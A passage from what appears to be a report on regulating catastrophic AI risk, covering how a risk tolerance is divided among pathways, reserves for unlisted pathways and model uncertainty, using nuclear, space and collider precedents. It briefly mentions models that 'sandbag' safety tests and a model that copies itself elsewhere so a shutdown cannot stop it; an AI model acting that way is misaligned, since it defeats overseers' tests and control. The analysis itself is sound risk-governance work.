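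A limit per month also restricts how fast a company can develop new models. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, works out by how much, using the AI Futures Project's scenario. In Gan's model, a frontier lab divides its computing power among customers, research on capabilities and research on safety. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control, and its hazard rate is

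$$\lambda = \left[h(F) + k(F)\,\frac{dF}{dt}\right] e^{-S}.$$

$F$ is the capability of the best model, on a scale from 0 at the start of the transition to 1 at the end. The first term, $h(F)$, is state hazard, the monthly danger of operating a model of that capability. The second term is step hazard, the danger of moving to a more capable model whose properties nobody knows yet. $S$ is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding 0.69 to it halves both hazards.

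Step and state hazards respond differently to delay. Suppose that reaching a certain capability carries a total step hazard of 1%. A lab that gets there in one year runs a risk of 1% a year, and a lab that takes ten years runs 0.1% a year. The slower lab would meet a yearly limit of 0.1% but still take the same 1% risk in total. It would also operate dangerous models for longer, which would raise its state hazard. Slowing down reduces the total risk only if something useful happens in the extra time. In one of Gan's comparisons, a rule cuts capability research to 7.7% of computing power and reserves a quarter for safety research. If the safety research achieves nothing, the rule raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

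If the regulator sets a ceiling $\bar c$ on the hazard rate, rearranging the formula gives the fastest permitted pace:

$$\frac{dF}{dt} \le \frac{\bar c\,e^{S} - h(F)}{k(F)}.$$

The lab may speed up as it learns more about safety and has to slow down as its models become more dangerous. If the state hazard alone exceeds the ceiling, even halting development completely does not bring the lab into compliance.

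Gan caps the hazard at 0.0492 a month for the industry, or about 1.6% a month for each of three companies. A second promise limits the delay of any milestone to 12 months, because a foreign rival might otherwise catch up. The transition takes 18 months at full speed, so it can take at most 30. At full speed, the hazard would exceed the cap after about 13 months, and three quarters of the total risk would fall in the last three months.

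Without safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 57 times the ceiling, so the lab has to halve it almost six times. If the lab uses all its computing power for safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months at the productivity Gan assumes, for a total of about 17 months. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as that, the halvings take more than 30 months and no policy can keep both promises.

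A lab also needs computing power to develop its models, so a productivity of 57% may not be enough. Gan describes a schedule that works at 69%. For a year, the lab puts all its computing power into safety research. It then develops its models at the original speed. Because its computing power has quadrupled by then, this takes an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest goes to safety. At 69% productivity, the schedule lowers the probability of catastrophe from the scenario's 75% to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years, and get nothing until the transition ends.

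If a regulator is too optimistic about safety research, either the risk ceiling or the schedule has to give way. At half the assumed productivity, a lab that obeys the ceiling by slowing down arrives 25 months late, and at a quarter it arrives 52 months late. Rules that fix the shares of computing power instead keep the dates the same and let the risk vary.

The ceiling only weakly limits total risk. A hazard held at the ceiling of 0.0492 a month for 30 months would give a 77% chance of catastrophe. Gan's schedule reaches only 8% because its hazard stays far below the ceiling most of the time. A regulator who wants to guarantee that total risk stays within 8% should limit the cumulative hazard to 0.083 for the whole period and let the monthly hazard vary within that limit.

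The results depend on the productivity of safety research, which nobody has measured. Gan derives it from the AI Futures Project's guess that risk assessments would lower the chance of takeover from 75% to 40%, and treats that policy as a 12-month pause. This implies that a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3% of all later hazard. Gan's schedule also works only if lessons from early models still help make much stronger ones safe. If half of that knowledge is lost, the schedule fails even at the assumed productivity.

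The model makes other simplifications that matter when dividing a tolerance. It has only one lab, so the figure of 1.6% per company comes from dividing by three and doesn't account for how three labs would behave. It also assumes that the danger ends when the transition does, that the lab obeys the rule, and that outsiders can measure the hazard.

Many forecasters put the risk far below 75%. Gan finds that a lower starting risk leaves the required productivity unchanged, but only because the ceiling falls in the same proportion. A regulator who began with a tolerance would hold the ceiling fixed. In Gan's scenario, the first model has a state hazard of about 2.8% a year before the lab has taken any steps, which is more than 900 times the illustrative loss-of-control budget of 3 in 100,000 a year. If the full-speed risk were 5% instead of 75%, the first model's hazard would still be about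 35 times the budget.

### The precedent of planetary protection

Space agencies have tried dividing one small probability among countries, missions and years. In the 1960s, scientists worried that microbes carried from Earth on spacecraft might multiply on Mars and ruin the search for native life. COSPAR, an international committee on space research, set limits on this risk. The working figure for Mars was a chance of about 1 in 1,000 over the whole period of exploration, shared among the American and Soviet programmes and any others that joined them. Each country then divided its share among its missions.

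To find out whether a mission was within its share, engineers used a formula named after Sidney Coleman and Carl Sagan. It multiplies the number of microbes on board by the chances that one survives the journey, reaches the surface, gets out of the spacecraft and grows. With invented numbers, 10,000 microbes, a 1 in 1,000 chance of arriving alive, a 1 in 100 chance of release and a 1 in 1,000 chance of growth give

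$$10^4 \times 10^{-3} \times 10^{-2} \times 10^{-3} = 10^{-4}.$$

The engineers could count microbes and test how well heat killed them, but nobody could test whether a microbe from Earth would grow on Mars. Lowering the assumed chance of growth from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million would make the calculated risk a thousand times smaller, so the same spacecraft would be allowed to carry a thousand times as many microbes.

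In 2012 the US National Research Council advised against this kind of multiplication for missions to icy bodies such as Jupiter's moon Europa. It would accept the calculation only if data clearly established each factor's value and variability and showed that the factors were independent. It recommended instead a series of yes-or-no questions, each about one factor, such as whether the destination has liquid water and whether organisms from the spacecraft could reach it. If any answer rules out contamination, the mission needs no special cleaning; otherwise, engineers must clean the spacecraft to a strict standard.

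AI developers face the same difficulty with a chain such as theft, misuse and mass death, where they can test the first link but have to guess the last. They could adopt similar steps, such as requiring a fixed set of safeguards if a model can help a novice make a pathogen. But yes-or-no answers cannot be added up to a total risk, so ten missions that each pass the steps look as safe as one, and so do ten AI developers. A regulator who relies on such steps therefore needs another way to limit the number of developers.

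## Pathways nobody has listed

Every division described so far gives budgets to pathways that someone has already thought of. Let $K$ be the yearly chance that a listed pathway leads to catastrophe, and $U$ the chance that only an unlisted one does. The total risk is $K + U$, so an analyst who understood every listed pathway perfectly would still have only a lower bound on it. Showing that the total is within a tolerance $T$ takes an upper bound, which means showing that

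$$U \le T - K.$$

In the earlier example, the tolerance is 10 in 100,000 a year. The three listed pathways may use 8 of that, and the remaining 2 is the reserve. Choosing that figure amounts to claiming that all the unlisted pathways together carry a risk of no more than 2 in 100,000 a year. Double counting among the listed pathways may offset part of the risk left out, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

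Experts at a workshop summarised by Jackson and colleagues saw this problem in many current AI risk models. There is also no objective test for whether a set of scenarios is sufficient. Coverage is partial even for cyberattacks, which have established classifications. The SaferAI team, for example, left out some cyber scenarios because they were rare. That is sensible when estimating average damage but risky when dividing a tolerance for catastrophic risk, since catastrophes are rare too. For loss of control, there are no past cases to check a list against.

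### The Reactor Safety Study

Nuclear reactors have now run long enough to test a famous risk estimate made by adding up known pathways to an accident. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, led by the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen, was meant to add up the probabilities of innumerable chains of component failures, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. His team studied two American reactors in detail, extended the results to 100, and estimated the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. The NRC's press release praised the study as realistic and described the risk from nuclear plants as very low.

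The NRC asked seven experts to review the study after complaints from Congress. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, thought the method was sound but the stated uncertainty was far too small. They could not tell whether the core melt figure was too high or too low. They were also not convinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by human error added as little risk as the study's team had concluded.

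The reviewers considered a complete list of accidents impossible even in principle, but they thought an analyst could show, with reasonable assurance, that the missing accidents contributed little to the total risk. They counted an omission as significant if it would at least double that total.

They disagreed about how much might be missing. Some had a "nagging uncertainty" that something would turn up. Some reasoned that any important unlisted accident should have produced warning signs during several hundred reactor-years of experience, and that none had appeared, except possibly a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. They concluded that unlisted accidents might multiply the risk by a small factor, but not by ten or more. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could be so confident about the sum of known and unknown accidents in such a complex system. The electricity industry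 was more optimistic. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* concluded that the study had understated the risk by a factor of less than four, if at all, and had more likely overstated it.

In January 1979 the NRC accepted the reviewers' findings and said in a policy statement that it no longer regarded the study's figure for overall accident risk as reliable. The NRC lawyer Stephen Lewis (1979) circulated the statement in March. Later that month, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, the operators misread what was happening, and part of the reactor's core melted.

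*Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2016), a NASA-funded paper, attributes the melting mainly to control-room instruments that were inadequate for diagnosing the problem. Rasmussen's team had left that factor out when estimating how often emergency cooling water would fail to reach the core. But they had identified small leaks and human error as important sources of risk, and Lewis and colleagues had criticised the NRC for not giving these enough priority. The list therefore included the general type of accident but omitted an important cause of it. An AI regulator could make the same mistake by listing "loss of control" and assuming the entry covers every way it could happen.

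By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,080 reactor-years and had three core-melt accidents, counting Fukushima as one. That is about 1 per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the rate Rasmussen's team predicted. Benjamin and colleagues classify only Fukushima as a known risk. One accident in about 15,000 reactor-years is close to the prediction, so by that classification the team estimated the accidents it listed fairly well but underestimated the total.

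Three accidents are weak evidence, though. If the true rate had been 1 in 20,000, there would still have been about a 4% chance of at least three. The study also covered American reactors, whereas Chernobyl was a Soviet design. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that the early risk may have been ten times the prediction, because two of the accidents fell within the first 4,000 reactor-years. That figure is less convincing, since any period chosen to end soon after an accident will make the rate look high.

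### How large the reserve should be

Benjamin and colleagues also examined rockets and the Space Shuttle, and used the results to suggest ratios of unknown to known risk for a new system. If the ratio is $m$ and the overall tolerance is $T$, the listed pathways may together use only $T/(1+m)$. The table applies their ratios to the tolerance of 10 in 100,000.

| Kind of system | Ratio of unknown to known risk | Left for listed pathways | Reserve |
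|---|---|---|---|
| At least 125 uses, with risk that has levelled off | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| New, little time pressure, safety ahead of cost and schedule, familiar technology | About 1 | 5 | 5 |
| New technology and significant time pressure, but safety still comes first | About 2 | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| New technology, significant time pressure, cost or schedule at least as important as safety | About 4 | 2 | 8 |
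| Technology well beyond existing knowledge, extreme time pressure, safety a low priority | Up to 9 | 1 | 9 |

The invented reserve of 2 in 100,000 implies a ratio of 0.25, far below the ratio suggested for any new system. Frontier AI is new, and companies are racing to develop it, so the fourth row is probably a better starting point. The budgets for biological misuse, cyber misuse and loss of control would then shrink from 3, 2 and 3 in 100,000 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.75.

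The ratio of four comes mainly from the Shuttle. Analysts later estimated that its true risk just before the Challenger disaster was about five times what a detailed analysis would have found at the time. Rockets follow a similar pattern. Across 19 launch systems, 28% of early launches failed, compared with about 7% of all launches. The Delta rocket did much better at first than the Soviet Soyuz family because engineers had already found many of the faults in Delta's predecessor.

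These ratios also include dangers that engineers knew about but underrated, such as the leaking seals that destroyed Challenger and the foam strike that destroyed Columbia. A regulator who separately corrects for underrated pathways should subtract their contribution before setting the reserve, to avoid counting the same error twice.

There are two stronger reasons to think the ratios are too low for AI. First, Benjamin and colleagues intend them for systems whose known risks have been fully analyzed, which isn't true of any AI system. Second, if an analyst lists half as many pathways, the known risk falls, and a fixed ratio then produces a smaller estimate of the unknown risk when the estimate should be larger. The ratio therefore has to rise as the list gets less complete.

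Rocket engineers also learned from failures by removing each cause after it appeared, and the chance of losing a vehicle typically halved after about 40 flights. Society cannot learn to prevent AI catastrophes by letting them happen repeatedly. Developers could learn some of the same lessons from near misses, but each more capable model may bring dangers that its predecessor did not have, so a developer cannot assume that it can safely shrink the reserve with every release.

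Everett and Dezfuli (2018) make the same correction more formally in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*. They define a completeness factor, the known risk divided by the total risk, and estimate it at around 0.3 for a system like the Shuttle. In their example, known causes give a 10% chance of failure, but combining this with the completeness factor and a prior estimate of 30%, based on experience with similar systems, gives 32%. A decision maker who looked only at the 10% might approve a system that is probably too dangerous.

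With a completeness factor of 0.3, an AI regulator would reserve 70% of the tolerance for unlisted pathways. But AI has no record of similar systems from which to estimate the factor or the prior, so the result would mostly reflect the analyst's assumptions. The method is useful in practice because it makes those assumptions visible. For example, an analyst who sets the reserve at zero has assumed a completeness factor of one, and others can ask the analyst to justify that.

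### Estimating what nobody has found

Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many species they have missed. The Good–Turing estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next observation belongs to a category nobody has seen before:

$$P(\text{new category}) \approx \frac{\text{categories seen exactly once}}{\text{total observations}}.$$

Suppose analysts sort 40 serious AI incidents by cause, and eight causes appear only once. The chance that the next incident has a new cause is about 8/40, or 20%. If incidents with new causes are as likely to become catastrophes as the rest, unlisted pathways account for about a fifth of the risk, which would justify reserving 2 of every 10 units of the overall tolerance for them.

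The formula is unreliable when there are few observations. The three reactor accidents each had a different main cause, so the formula gives 3/3, or 100%. Minor AI incidents are more common, but most of them may have different causes from those that could kill millions.

The estimate also assumes that future incidents will have the same mix of causes as past ones. Campos and colleagues give an example of how a new ability can change that mix. A model might increase biological risk through knowledge it acquired in training, but once models can take in very long documents, a user can supply the knowledge instead. Incident records from before that change would not include the new pathway.

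The rate of discovery can also help estimate how many pathways remain unlisted. If three equally thorough searches find 12, 6 and 3 new pathways, and each later search finds half as many as the one before, about three remain. But one of those three could carry more risk than the 21 already found combined. The finds may also dwindle because everyone is searching in the same places, which could make the estimate too low.

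A regulator could estimate how many pathways are missing by hiring two teams to list them separately. If one team lists 20 pathways, the other lists 15, and 10 appear on both lists, the estimated total is $20 \times 15 / 10 = 30$. Together the teams have found 25, so about five are missing. This assumes that the teams search independently and that every pathway is equally easy to find. The estimate will be too low if the teams' lists overlap more because they have read the same papers, or if some pathways are hard for anyone to imagine.

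All these methods are more likely to miss unusual dangers than to flag ones that aren't real. So a regulator can reasonably enlarge the reserve when the results suggest that a lot is missing, but should not treat results suggesting that little is missing as a reason to shrink it.

### Searching more systematically

A better search can at least move pathways from the unlisted group to the listed one. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, object that assessors mostly test for dangers that people already talk about. They instead start from a classification of the system's "aspects", which include its capabilities, specialist knowledge, tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect.

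Assessors consider how each aspect of the system could cause harm, either because the system does something very well or because it does it badly, and how aspects could combine. They trace chains of events forward from the system to possible harms, and backward from harms to what would make them possible. They then estimate the likelihood and severity of each risk in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and record the assumptions behind each estimate.

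This should find pathways that a list of familiar scenarios would miss, and it shows outsiders where the assessors have looked. But it cannot cover every combination, because a classification with 50 aspects has 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. Assessors will also not find a danger that depends on an aspect the classification leaves out. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that no current method can guarantee safety. They recommend an "ample buffer" for risks that nobody can foresee, but they do not say how large it should be.

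Campos and colleagues propose adding open-ended red-teaming, in which testers probe a trained model for dangers without keeping to a set list of risks. Both company staff and outsiders would take part, with enough time, expertise and access to the model, and the company would promise not to suppress the outsiders' findings. A serious new danger would prompt closer review and then a new risk analysis.

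Red-teaming is well suited to finding abilities that nobody predicted before training. It is less likely to reveal a pathway that depends on millions of users or on interactions between several companies' models. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that failing to get a model to show an ability does not establish that the model lacks it, so red-teaming, like other tests, gives only a lower bound on what the model can do.

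When either method finds an existing pathway, $K$ rises and $U$ falls by the same amount. The total risk stays the same until someone acts on the discovery.

### Protection that does not need a complete list

A limit on how often AI systems may escape their developers' control covers causes of escape that nobody has listed, just as the nuclear limit on core damage covers unlisted causes of damage. The overall tolerance therefore needs a reserve only for unlisted pathways that lead to catastrophe without an escape.

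This works only if the regulator counts actual escapes. An analyst who instead estimates their frequency by adding up the frequencies of the known causes gets another lower bound. Rasmussen's team had this problem when they estimated the frequency of core melts, because their list of causes left out part of what happened at Three Mile Island.

Some safeguards also work regardless of the cause. A reactor's containment can hold back radioactive material whether a broken pipe or an operator's mistake damaged the core. Comparable protections against AI catastrophes include power grids that staff can run by hand and hospital stocks of protective equipment. A safeguard that prevents nine in ten catastrophes on every pathway cuts the risk from unlisted pathways by 90%, even though nobody knows how large that risk was.

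Fixing a known danger sometimes protects against other dangers too. After the Columbia disaster, NASA began photographing the Shuttle in orbit to look for foam damage. Benjamin and colleagues note that the photographs also helped protect crews against tiny meteoroids and space debris. A narrower fix, such as a filter for one known type of harmful request, would do little to protect against other pathways.

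Nobody can test a safeguard against a pathway that nobody has imagined, and a pathway may be dangerous because it gets around the usual safeguards. For example, a developer's emergency shutdown will not stop a model that has already copied itself elsewhere. Regulators should require general safeguards but be cautious about reducing, in return, the share of the risk tolerance reserved for unlisted pathways.

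### When someone finds a new pathway

Suppose the regulator has divided the whole tolerance into budgets of 3, 2 and 3 in 100,000 for three pathways, plus a reserve of 2 in 100,000. Researchers then discover a fourth pathway. The regulator now knows that the listed risk is higher than it seemed, although the discovery has not made the world more dangerous.

If the new pathway carries a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year, the reserve can cover it without changes to the other budgets, leaving a reserve of 1 in 100,000 a year. This may be enough if a planned search found the pathway and the regulator had expected such a discovery. If an accident or a near miss revealed the pathway, the list was probably less complete than the regulator thought, and the regulator should rebuild the reserve by cutting the existing budgets.

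The reserve can't cover a new pathway with a risk of 4 in 100,000. To keep the reserve at 2, the regulator has to fit risks of 3, 2, 3 and 4 into the remaining 8. Cutting each by a third gives budgets of 2, 1.3, 2 and 2.7. Developers who barely met their old budgets now exceed the new ones and must strengthen their safeguards or withdraw some models.

They will need time to do this, as aviation regulators do when they discover a defect in aircraft already flying. AEC's *Reaction time evaluation for events governed by wear out processes* describes European guidance that limits the extra risk before a repair to a small fraction of the aircraft's life.

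An AI regulator could set the deadline by limiting the total extra risk. In the example, the listed pathways and the reserve now add up to 14 in 100,000 a year, which is 4 over the tolerance. If the regulator accepts at most 1 in 100,000 of extra risk in total, developers have three months. If the new pathway carried a risk of 52 in 100,000 a year instead, they would have one week.

Developers have to stop some activity if they miss the deadline, or if the new pathway's risk alone exceeds the tolerance and nobody can reduce it quickly. The stop can be narrow. For example, if the danger comes from a model's ability to read very long documents, the company might disable only that feature. A developer cannot disable a feature in copies people have already downloaded, so a model released for download needs a larger reserve from the start.

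The regulator also needs to decide when to look for new pathways. Participants in the workshop on risk modelling generally agreed that new evidence should trigger updates to a risk model, in addition to any scheduled updates. Possible triggers include a much more capable AI model, a new kind of attack, or the failure of an important assumption.

But reallocation can discourage companies from looking for new pathways. A company that reports one may lose part of its allowance, while a competitor that never searched keeps its own. The workshop's participants saw a similar problem with legal liability, and suggested protecting people who disclose risks in good faith. A regulator could also use the reserve first for pathways that companies report promptly, and spread any further cuts across all developers, not just the company that found the pathway.

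## Whether the division survives large model uncertainty

A risk estimate can be wrong because some of its inputs are poor, such as a bad guess at how many groups want to build a biological weapon. It can also be wrong because the risk model itself is wrong, for instance if it treats two safeguards as independent when one flaw disables both. Analysts can describe input uncertainty by replacing each number with a range, but these ranges do not capture model uncertainty because analysts calculate them assuming the model is right. The error from either source can be far larger than a pathway budget of a few in 100,000 a year.

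### When the inputs are uncertain

Suppose the budget for biological misuse is 3 in 100,000 a year. An analyst's median estimate of the true risk is 1 in 100,000, and the 95th percentile is 10 in 100,000, leaving a 5% chance that the risk is higher.

A lognormal distribution is a common way to represent this kind of uncertainty. It treats an estimate as equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low. If the 95th percentile is $k$ times the median, then

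$$\sigma = \frac{\ln k}{1.645}, \qquad \frac{\text{mean}}{\text{median}} = e^{\sigma^2/2}.$$

The mean is about 2.7 times the median with $k = 10$ and about 50 times the median with $k = 100$, because a few very high possibilities pull the mean up. The table compares both cases with the budget of 3 in 100,000.

| Figure the regulator uses | 95th percentile 10 times the median | 95th percentile 100 times the median |
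|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 (within budget) | 1 (within budget) |
| Mean | 2.7 (within budget) | 50 (over budget) |
| 95th percentile | 10 (over budget) | 100 (over budget) |

(Figures are per 100,000 a year.)

The same estimate can therefore pass or fail depending on which figure the regulator compares with the budget. If the rules don't specify which figure to use, a company can pick the median.

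The mean is the natural choice when the tolerance is a probability of catastrophe. If the yearly risk is equally likely to be zero or 2%, the chance of a catastrophe this year is 1%. Means also add up correctly however the pathways are correlated, unlike medians. Suppose three pathways each have a median risk of 1 in 100,000 and a mean risk of 50 in 100,000. The medians add up to 3 in 100,000, which is within a tolerance of 10 in 100,000, but the means add up to 150 in 100,000, which is 15 times the tolerance.

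The drawback is that the mean depends heavily on the part of the distribution that experts know least about. In the wider case, 88% of the mean comes from the worst 5% of possible values. An analyst who lowers the 95th percentile from 100 in 100,000 to 10 in 100,000 cuts the mean by a factor of 19 without changing the best guess. Analysts can easily set that percentile too low in good faith, and the reviewers of the Reactor Safety Study thought its team had done so.

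(A lognormal distribution has no upper limit, whereas a probability can't exceed 100%. Capping it at 100% lowers the mean in the wider case from 50 to about 48 in 100,000, so the correction hardly matters here.)

### Errors that all the pathways share

Overestimates and underestimates for different pathways cancel in the total if the errors are independent and there are enough pathways. With 100 equal pathways, each as uncertain as in the narrower case above, the total would usually lie within about 50% of its mean. With three pathways, much less of the error would cancel.

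Estimates of AI risk probably also share many of their errors. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, expect highly capable models to be able to "sandbag", or deliberately underperform on tests. If they do, every estimate that relies on those tests will be too low. Estimates will also share errors if the analysts for every pathway consult the same few experts, or if they all assume that companies can prevent the theft of their models. A Bayesian network does not correct a shared error that is already in its starting estimates.

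If the error is entirely shared, the 95th percentile of the total stays ten times its median, whether there are three pathways or 100.

Suppose three pathways have estimated risks of 3, 2 and 3 in 100,000, each equal to its budget, and each estimate has a 10% chance of being ten times too low. The mean total risk is 15.2 in 100,000 whether or not the errors are independent, which exceeds a tolerance of 10 in 100,000. The chance that all three estimates are too low, making the total risk 80 in 100,000, is 1 in 1,000 if the errors are independent and 1 in 10 if the pathways share the same error. A regulator who finds a mistake in one pathway's estimate should therefore check the others for the same mistake before changing any budgets.

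### When the model itself is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is only the risk if the argument behind it is sound. If $X$ is the catastrophe and $A$ means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A).$$

The second term is the chance that the analysis is flawed, multiplied by the risk if it is. Suppose analysts calculate a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year for one pathway. There is a 1% chance that their analysis has a serious flaw, and if it does, the risk is 1% a year. Then

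$$P(X) = 0.99 \times 0.00001 + 0.01 \times 0.01 \approx 0.00011.$$

The total is about 11 in 100,000. The possible flaw alone contributes 10 in 100,000, or 1 in 10,000, which is the illustrative regulator's entire tolerance for all pathways. Even if the developer reduced the calculated risk to zero, the total would fall only to about 10 in 100,000. Further safeguards would help much more if they also worked when the analysis is wrong.

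A 1% chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues collected some rough evidence on how often careful people make mistakes:

- One statistical study estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted.
- Hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1–2% of the time when they give drugs.
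- About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying.

AI risk models are new and nobody has checked one against a catastrophe, so their error rate is unlikely to be much lower than these figures. However, none of the figures measures that rate, and many of the errors they count would not change a conclusion.

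Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws into three kinds. The background theory may be inadequate, the model may apply a good theory badly, or the calculation may contain a mistake. When Lord Kelvin estimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years, nobody knew that radioactive decay heats the planet, so his theory was incomplete. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the physics but left one reaction out of their model. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

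An AI risk model could be wrong because analysts misunderstand how training produces an AI system's goals, omit the possibility that two AI systems cooperate, or enter a monthly figure as a yearly one. Checking the arithmetic would catch only the last of these errors.

### Lessons from particle colliders

Physicists have found it hard to show that a catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York, some people worried that it might create "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. An influential analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation. Its argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error.

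The safety case did contain a flaw. It relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions, but people can only observe a planet that has survived, however lucky it was. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed and corrected this. Their corrected estimate of the risk was below 1 in a trillion a year, so the flaw did not mean that the collider was dangerous, but it shows that experts can miss a significant gap in a high-stakes argument for years.

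Claims about the later Large Hadron Collider were even more confident. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below $10^{-40}$ that it would create a dangerous black hole. No human argument is that reliable, so the number is mainly an estimate of the risk assuming the physics is right.

The written safety analysis, which Mangano co-authored, was more useful. It first argued that any black holes would evaporate at once. In case they didn't, it considered whether they could lose their electric charge. In case that argument failed too, it pointed out that cosmic rays would have made similar black holes inside dense stars, and that these would have destroyed the stars long ago, yet the stars still exist. The collider would be dangerous only if all three arguments failed.

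Independent arguments can greatly reduce the risk from flaws. In the AI example, if a second, independent argument also had a 1% chance of failure, the chance that both fail would be 0.01%, and the flaw's contribution would fall from 10 in 100,000 to 0.1 in 100,000. But if a tenth of the flaws affect both arguments, the contribution is still about 1 in 100,000. A common cause can defeat two redundant channels on an aircraft in the same way.

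### How confident an AI regulator would have to be

The formula also shows how reliable an analysis has to be before it can demonstrate compliance. Even if the calculated risk is zero, the chance of a flaw must satisfy

$$P(\text{not } A) \le \frac{\text{pathway budget}}{P(X \mid \text{not } A)}.$$

If a flaw makes the analysis worthless, the regulator has to rely on an estimate of the risk made without it. The experts in the Delphi study put the chance of catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities at about 2.5% a year. With a budget of 3 in 100,000, the chance of such a flaw could be at most 0.12%. Someone who thought the risk without the analysis was only 0.1% a year could accept a 3% chance of a flaw.

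Two people can therefore read the same analysis, find no mistakes in it, and still disagree about whether the pathway is within budget. A fairly good analysis is enough to convince someone who already thinks a catastrophe is unlikely, but someone who starts from the experts' figure needs better evidence than anyone can provide for loss of control today.

One objection to this reasoning is that a flaw could just as well mean that the true risk is lower. Ord and colleagues agree that this is possible for ordinary estimates, but when the calculated risk is one in a billion, the true risk can be only slightly lower and could be much higher. The correction matters much less for high estimates, since a small chance of a flaw barely changes an estimate of 10%. Model uncertainty therefore makes it much harder to show that a risk is within a tiny budget than to show that it is far over it.

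Another objection is that the argument would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil, because nobody can prove that it won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for this to happen, so *not* dropping the pencil seems equally likely to cause a disaster and the two risks cancel out. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which discusses how to respond to warnings of catastrophe, adds that worries about acting on minuscule probabilities don't apply to AI, because the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny.

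The argument could also be wrong. Ord and colleagues test this with a report that gives a risk of one in a billion, which their method raises to one in a million. Even if there is a 90% chance that their method is wrong and the report is right, the combined estimate is still about one in ten million, 100 times the report's figure.

### The case against numerical shares

If the uncertainty is this large, perhaps regulators should not give pathways numerical budgets. Critics can point to three problems, each with a partial answer.

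A budget of 2.67 in 100,000 is falsely precise, because it gives three significant figures when nobody knows even the first. People tend to trust numbers more than they should. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) calls this "quantitative bias", although it favours quantifying AI risk. Adding detail can make the problem worse. Experts at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues summarised doubted that the available data justified more complex risk models, since their results can depend heavily on poorly supported assumptions.

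A regulator can fix part of this problem by rounding budgets to the nearest power of ten and giving ranges for estimates. But a regulator that uses no numbers still has to make the choice. *Big Bang, Low Bar* compares AI with the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned against launching even though they had no large statistical trials to support the warning. NASA still had to decide whether to launch, with only rough expert judgement to go on.

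Numbers also make it possible to compare risks across domains when one team's "low" may mean 1 in 1,000 and another's 1 in a million. That is a good reason to use rough numbers to decide where to work on safety, but a weaker reason to use them as a pass mark, because the result may depend on digits that nobody knows.

A risk limit gives companies a reason to produce estimates that fall within it, and they can do so without making any obviously false claim. For example, if an analyst multiplies five factors and lowers each by a third, the product falls by a factor of 7.6. Collman and colleagues argue that AI companies have strong incentives to avoid an honest estimate of total risk, because it could discourage investors and lead policymakers to question whether the companies should exist.

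Setting the limit in advance stops a company from moving the limit, but the company can still adjust the risk estimate. As one remedy, Koessler and colleagues suggest having different assessors estimate each step of a biological attack, such as acquiring the materials and releasing the weapon. An assessor who sees only one step can't easily adjust that estimate to reach a desired total, though one who wants the product released can still guess whether to raise or lower it.

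Outside auditors would help more, provided they are independent. The workshop's participants warned that an organisation should not audit a developer it has sold services to. A company could still influence an independent auditor by controlling what information the auditor receives, so auditors also need access to the company's own test results.

Nobody can show that a model of AI catastrophe is accurate without data from the catastrophes it is meant to help prevent. The same problem leads the US Navy to exclude probabilities from the certification of its submarines. Touzet and colleagues explain that its SUBSAFE programme, which ensures that hulls stay watertight, accepts only verifiable evidence, such as measurements and test results.

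The best reply is that written estimates let people see where they disagree. Collman and colleagues want companies to publish numbers, even if they are guesses, so that others can dispute them. Suppose one expert puts a pathway's annual risk at 1 in 100,000 and another puts it at 100 in 100,000. Once they write down each step, they may discover that they agree about the number of attackers and disagree only about how much an AI model helps a novice. Researchers can then run a trial to measure that help. If the estimate assumed that 10% of novices would succeed with the AI model and 30% do, the figure for that step is too low by a factor of three.

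Jackson and colleagues call this partial validation and consider it a promising and neglected line of research. Analysts can also vary each input to see which ones change the result most, and test those first. But a trial with novices can't show whether the police would stop a real attack or how many people it would kill, so a risk model may pass every available test and still be wrong about the final step.

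These replies justify estimating and publishing the risk of each pathway, but not letting a company proceed just because its own estimate is below its share.

### Upper bounds and safety margins

A regulator could compare the budget with a pessimistic estimate, such as the 95th percentile, instead of the mean. This handles uncertain inputs reasonably well, provided the regulator does not add a second margin for the same uncertainty.

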